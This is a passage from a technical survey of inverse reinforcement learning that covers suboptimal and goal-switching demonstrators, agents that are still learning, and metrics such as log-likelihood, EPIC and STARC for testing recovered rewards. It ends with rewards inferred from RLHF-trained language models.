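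Suppose the two-prize agent mistakenly stops at S, and scale the rewards so that a + b = 1. The true reward is then (a, b) = (0.33, 0.67), and stopping falls short of the optimal value by 0.27. If the observer assumes a shortfall of at most 0.3, it keeps the rewards with a ≥ 0.32, including the true one. Lowering the bound to 0.1 leaves only those with a ≥ 0.42, which excludes the true reward.

Given correct bounds, the observer may not need any good demonstrators, as long as the demonstrators' different skills together cover the task. One experiment used 20 × 20 grids with 20 portals, each of which moves the agent to another square. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and otherwise took the best route without portals. Under the recovered reward, the truly optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all 20. With a maximum entropy method, the shortfall only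 dropped from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method fitted the reward to every demonstrator's mistakes.

A second experiment trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool and made dummy calls to the other four. The trained model rated the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum entropy version averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

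If nobody knows the bounds, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance. The observer then needs another way to judge performance, which is much of what the recovered reward was meant to provide.

### Goals that switch

An agent may also change its goal partway through the record. Zhu and colleagues assume that an animal has a fixed number of reward functions, which they call intentions, and that its chance of switching depends only on its current intention. They estimate the switching rates and the rewards by expectation-maximization, treating the current intention as a hidden variable and using inverse action-value iteration to recover each intention's reward. The observer has to choose the number of intentions and assume that the agent chooses actions by a softmax rule under all of them.

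They applied the method to records of 20 mice that moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. Half the mice were short of water. For this group, a criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured a model with two intentions. One, labelled "thirsty", led straight to the water, and the other, labelled "tired", led back to the entrance. The thirsty intention was more probable early in a run and the tired one later.

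Zhu and colleagues conclude that animals probably switch goals abruptly, because their method predicted held-out runs better than DIRL, which assumes that goals change gradually. But their method also beat DIRL on a simulated grid when each allowed only one goal, so part of its advantage does not come from switching. A single unchanging reward could also explain why the mice turned back, if the state included how much they had drunk.

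In another data set, nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The correct spout changed whenever a mouse had been choosing well for a while. Two intentions fitted the data about as well as three, but Zhu and colleagues used three because they were easier to interpret biologically.

| Intention | What the mouse did | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | repeated a choice after success, switched after failure | 86% |
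| Disengaged | repeated a choice after success, chose at random after failure | 64% |
| Exploration | usually switched, whatever had happened | 56% |

A disengaged mouse may want water as much as before but not be paying attention. The method applies the same choice rule throughout, so it can describe this lapse only as a change in reward. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in a real data set, and a better fit to the mouse's actions would not show whether its reward or its way of choosing had changed.

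### Agents that are still learning

An agent that does not yet know which actions give high reward will make mistakes that an observer could take for preferences. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* treats the agent's estimate of the reward weights as changing over time, and tries to recover the whole history of that estimate. To keep the problem manageable, it assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect which cases arrive later, so the agent has no need to plan ahead.

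The observer must also assume something about how the agent learns. One version of the method assumes Bayesian updating and samples the unseen outcomes. The other assumes only that the agent's beliefs change gradually. The test used simulated agents with known beliefs, which matched donated livers to patients using features from real transplant records. The table gives the average error in the estimated beliefs.

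| How the simulated agent learned | Method that assumes no learning | Assumes Bayesian updating | Assumes gradual drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| All at once, halfway through a record | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Improved, then partly forgot | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

The Bayesian version did best when its assumption held. When the agent learned everything at once, the Bayesian version was hardly better than assuming that all features matter equally, which gave an error of 0.238.

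The method was then applied to American liver allocations from 1995 to 2020. It ranked INR, a measure of blood clotting, as the least important of eight features in 2000. INR's estimated weight rose after 2002, when a scoring system that relies heavily on it came into use, fell as exceptions to the score multiplied, and rose again after a cap on exceptions in 2015. The method had no information about these events, so the agreement between them and its estimates is encouraging. Bilirubin, which is also part of the score, fits less well, because its estimated importance did not rise until 2008.

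Even where the dates match, the weights may not show what doctors had learned. A doctor who followed the new score without believing in it would have produced the same record, and the method's output would have wrongly indicated a change in belief. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* therefore presents its results as a description of how an agent effectively behaves, and does not claim to identify the agent's real intentions.

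## How recovered rewards are tested

An observer with the wrong model of the agent can often find a reward that fits the observed actions perfectly, so a good fit is only weak evidence that the reward is right. The table lists goodness of fit and three harder tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a pass shows | What else can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the recorded actions | The reward and agent model are a possible explanation | The trivial reward, or one that overfits a short record |
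| Predicting actions kept out of the fitting | The explanation does not rest on accidents of the record | The trivial reward, given enough data |
| Earning a lot under the true reward | Someone could use the reward to train a good agent for this environment | Any reward with the same best policy there |
| Predicting behaviour after the environment changes | The reward captures more than the agent's old habits | Rewards that differ in ways this particular change does not reveal |

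### Log-likelihood on old and new choices

The usual measure for the first two tests is the average log-probability of the agent's n choices under the fitted model:

(1/n) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ).

The best possible score is 0, for a model that is certain of every action and always right. A model that gives two possible actions equal probability scores log 0.5, or about −0.693.

Here are the scores of several rewards for the two-prize agent with soft values and σ = 1. The last two columns are long-run averages.

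| Reward | The recorded run "go, stop" | New choices at S | New choices at S, road half blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1), the truth | −0.361 | −0.638 | −0.692 |
| (−5, 10) | almost 0 | −4.70 | −4.53 |
| Trivial reward, log π | −0.361 | −0.638 | −0.735 |
| None, guessing evenly | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Checking the reward (−5, 10) against new choices immediately shows that it is wrong. It implies that the agent stops at S less than once in a million visits, but the agent stops on a third of them.

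The trivial reward performs exactly as well as the true reward until the road changes. When the road is half-blocked, the trivial reward performs worse than guessing, because its reward for setting off still includes the value that reaching M had on the old road.

A correct reward can still get a low score. On the half-blocked road, even the true reward predicts the agent's choices only slightly better than guessing, because the agent is nearly indifferent there. Log-likelihoods are therefore useful mainly for comparing models on the same choices.

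### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues ran the second test on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, collected over 12 weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, they estimated the reward from a fifth of the remaining trips and kept 7,403 for testing. The reward had 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns.

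| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax with ordinary action values (better of two versions) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The 78.8% is the average share of the route's length that the predicted and actual routes had in common, not the share of trips that the model predicted correctly. This is a much looser measure than the exact match used for Google Maps. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route already gives 72.4%, so the learned reward added about six percentage points.

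Maximum entropy also gave the drivers' routes a higher average log-probability than the ordinary softmax rule did (−6.85 compared with −7.91), which makes a typical route about 2.9 times as probable. These are training routes according to the paper's text but withheld routes according to its table, so it is unclear whether this result came from the first test or the second.

Each destination creates a slightly different decision problem, so the test is a little harder than predicting more choices in the same problem. But the road network was the same throughout, so the test didn't measure how well the reward would predict drivers' response to a new toll or a closed bridge.

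### Value under the true reward

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true reward and can check how much an agent would earn by planning with the recovered one. If π̂ is the best policy for the recovered reward, the *value difference* is

V(s₀) − V_π̂(s₀),

with both values computed under the true reward. In the two-prize example, planning with the trivial reward leads to M, just as planning with the true reward does, so the value difference is 0. On the half-blocked road it still leads to M, which is worth 0.45 instead of 0.5, so the value difference is 0.05.

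*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this test can mislead. A good reward can get a bad score if the planning algorithm fails to find its best policy. The test can also give a perfect score to a bad reward. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the recovered reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent still goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B.

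Gleave and colleagues also found that test results depend on which learner the researcher tests. In a simulated maze where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal, they compared the learner that AIRL trains alongside the reward with new learners trained from scratch on the finished reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Learner trained alongside it | New learner, same maze | New learner, wall moved |
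|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons of trajectories | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Testing only the original learners would have made AIRL's rewards look about as good as the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards were reasonable along the paths the original learners took, but not along those that new learners tried.

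### Distances between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues propose comparing two rewards directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other is no use, because shaping and rescaling can make equivalent rewards look completely different. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

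Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are both drawn at random, and m̄ is the average of m over all states. If someone shapes R with a function h, the changes in these terms cancel and C stays the same. The distance is then

√((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the C values of the two rewards. Rescaling a reward does not affect the correlation. Equivalent rewards have distance 0, and opposite rewards have distance 1.

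The next table compares the true two-prize reward with the trivial one, at σ = 1. The end of the episode counts as a third state with no rewards, and all states, actions and steps have equal weight. For the true reward, m is 0.25 at S, 0.5 at M and 0 at the end, so m̄ is 0.25. Stopping at S therefore has C = 0.5 + 0 − 0.25 − 0.225 = 0.025.

| Step | True reward | Its C | Trivial reward | Its C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
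| S: stop | 0.5 | 0.025 | −1.091 | 0.128 |
| S: go | 0 | −0.025 | −0.409 | 0.078 |
| M: stop | 1 | 0.275 | −0.313 | 0.969 |
| M: go | 0 | −0.725 | −1.313 | −0.031 |

The correlation is 0.71 and the EPIC distance is 0.38. The trivial reward, log π, is a shaped version of the true one, but its shaping depends on the old transitions. EPIC does not assume those transitions, so the distance between the two rewards is not zero.

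Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from planning with the wrong reward is at most

16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) × the EPIC distance,

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K is at least 1, and it grows if the sample of transitions used for the comparison poorly covers what the two optimal policies do. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is at least 160 times the size of the reward, so a distance of 0.38 guarantees very little.

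The choice of sample can also hide a serious error. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that was identical to the true one except for a larger prize at a remote spot in the maze. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's paths and 0.017 on random ones, because both rarely reached that spot. On a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.397. Learners trained on this reward did as badly as those trained on AIRL's reward.

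A very broad sample can include transitions unlike those a learned reward was trained on, where its values may be inaccurate. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes this criticism of EPIC.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the environment's actual transitions instead. In one version of their measure, the researcher picks any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and replaces each reward with

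r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_π(s′) − V_π(s).

This removes the shaping. The researcher then divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between them. On the open road, the distance between the true and trivial two-prize rewards is 0, because they rank all policies in the same order. With the half-blocked road's transitions, the distance is 0.28, on the same scale as EPIC's. A STARC distance of 0 is therefore reassuring only about the environment for which the researcher computed it.

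Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the loss from using the recovered reward to choose between two policies. As a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, this loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For at least one pair of policies, it is also at least a smaller constant times the distance, so a large distance means that the recovered reward can lead to a large loss. EPIC has no such lower bound. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random problems, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

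STARC distances are harder to estimate when states are continuous. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the correct distance is 0. They estimated the distance to the negated reward at 1.71. Both estimates were inaccurate, but they correctly placed the shaped copy closer to the true reward.

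All these distances require the true reward, which is unknown for an agent such as a taxi driver. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards that different methods recover and placing more trust in those that several methods agree on. But agreement is weak evidence if the methods share an assumption. For the two-prize agent, the margin rule and maximum likelihood with nonnegative weights both gave (0, 1), which is wrong about the small prize.

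### Predictions in a changed environment

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and also tested whether its rewards would still work in a different body. They trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run and recovered a reward from its runs. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the recovered reward. The original ant had run sideways, but the altered one turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs.

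This ant scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. Fu and colleagues transferred GAIL's policy without further training, and it scored −59 and did not move the ant forwards. On a standard ant task with no change of body, GAIL had imitated better, scoring 1,359 points to 1,089 for AIRL with a state-only reward, so it would have done better on the third test despite failing the fourth.

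The comparison somewhat favors AIRL, because GAIL's policy was not trained on the new body. It shows that having a reward to retrain on helps, but the gap between 130 and 316 suggests that AIRL's reward was inaccurate.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Fu and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward using randomly generated problems with 16 states. The true reward depended only on the state. When they restricted AIRL to state-only rewards, it recovered the true reward, and the resulting policy was optimal under new transitions. When they also let the reward depend on the action, AIRL recovered the trivial reward. Under the new transitions, a policy trained on that reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

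The evidence on how reliably AIRL's rewards transfer is mixed. When Fu and colleagues moved the maze's wall, state-only rewards consistently led a new learner to the goal, but Gleave and colleagues got the poor scores in the table above. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports good transfer in both the maze and ant tasks, using a different combination of learning algorithms. Its tests used six saved versions of the reward in each task, with five random seeds. Success seems to depend heavily on how the researcher trains the reward and the new learner, which the theory behind AIRL does not cover.

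With people, the fourth test could be a randomised field experiment. The researcher would fit a structural model to the control group, use it to predict the treated group's behaviour, and compare the prediction with what that group did. If the treatment is a fixed payment for sending a child to school, all shaped versions of the true reward predict the same response, as they did for the bonus at S. A correct prediction would then support the agent model without showing which of these rewards is right. A treatment that changed what schooling leads to, such as better access to jobs, would help distinguish these rewards.

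### Rewards inferred from language models

Developers often train language models on an explicit reward, so an observer can try to infer the reward from a model's answers and compare the result with the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, a separate reward model scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

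Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, recovered rewards from two very small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained each model with a reward that penalised toxic text, then treated the trained model's outputs as expert demonstrations and the original model's outputs as inferior ones. Their recovered reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the original model's internal representation of a text. They chose the weights with a margin method, which penalised the reward more heavily when it scored a toxic text above a harmless one.

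Joselowitz and colleagues tested recovered rewards on 500 sentences, half of them toxic. The reward recovered from the smaller model classified 84% correctly, and the one from the larger model 89%. They also used the recovered rewards to train new models and measured how likely these were to produce toxic text.

| Model | Before RLHF | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
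|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The recovered reward worked about as well as the original, although in the larger model neither had much effect.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence about the training reward, because they compare the recovered reward with the sentences' labels. The recovered rewards classified the sentences slightly more accurately than the training reward did, so they must have disagreed with it on some of them. The fitting also used 1,500 labelled sentences, so some of the accuracy may come from those labels instead of the model's behaviour. But when the original RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, no better than chance, which suggests that accuracy does depend on what the model learned.

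Joselowitz and colleagues also found many rewards that worked about equally well. Over 60 rounds of fitting, they picked out eight good rewards for the smaller model. Some of these mainly rewarded harmless text, while others mainly penalised toxic text. They see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task, but it is a drawback for an auditor who wants to know which reward the model was trained on.

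For a language model, the first test is especially easy to pass. The model's actions are the words or word fragments it produces, and anyone with access to its probabilities can compute the trivial reward, log π, for each one.

It is more informative to compare these probabilities with those from before RLHF. Chen and colleagues use a version of the softmax rule in which the agent incurs a penalty for departing from a reference policy μ, and Joselowitz and colleagues included such a penalty in their RLHF training. If we treat a whole answer as one action, the rule implies

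r(answer) = ε log[π(answer)/μ(answer)] + a constant for each prompt,

where μ is the model before RLHF and ε is the strength of the penalty. If training doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, the first answer's reward was higher by ε log 4, or about 1.39ε. This assumes that training found the best possible policy, and it does not allow comparisons between answers to different prompts.

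Even if the recovered reward matched the training reward perfectly, the model's goals would remain uncertain. The match would show that training had shifted the model's answers as intended, but a model that had only learned to avoid certain words could give the same answers. To tell the difference, an auditor would need a test more like the ant's, such as prompts where a hostile message contains no offensive words or where a helpful answer has to quote some.
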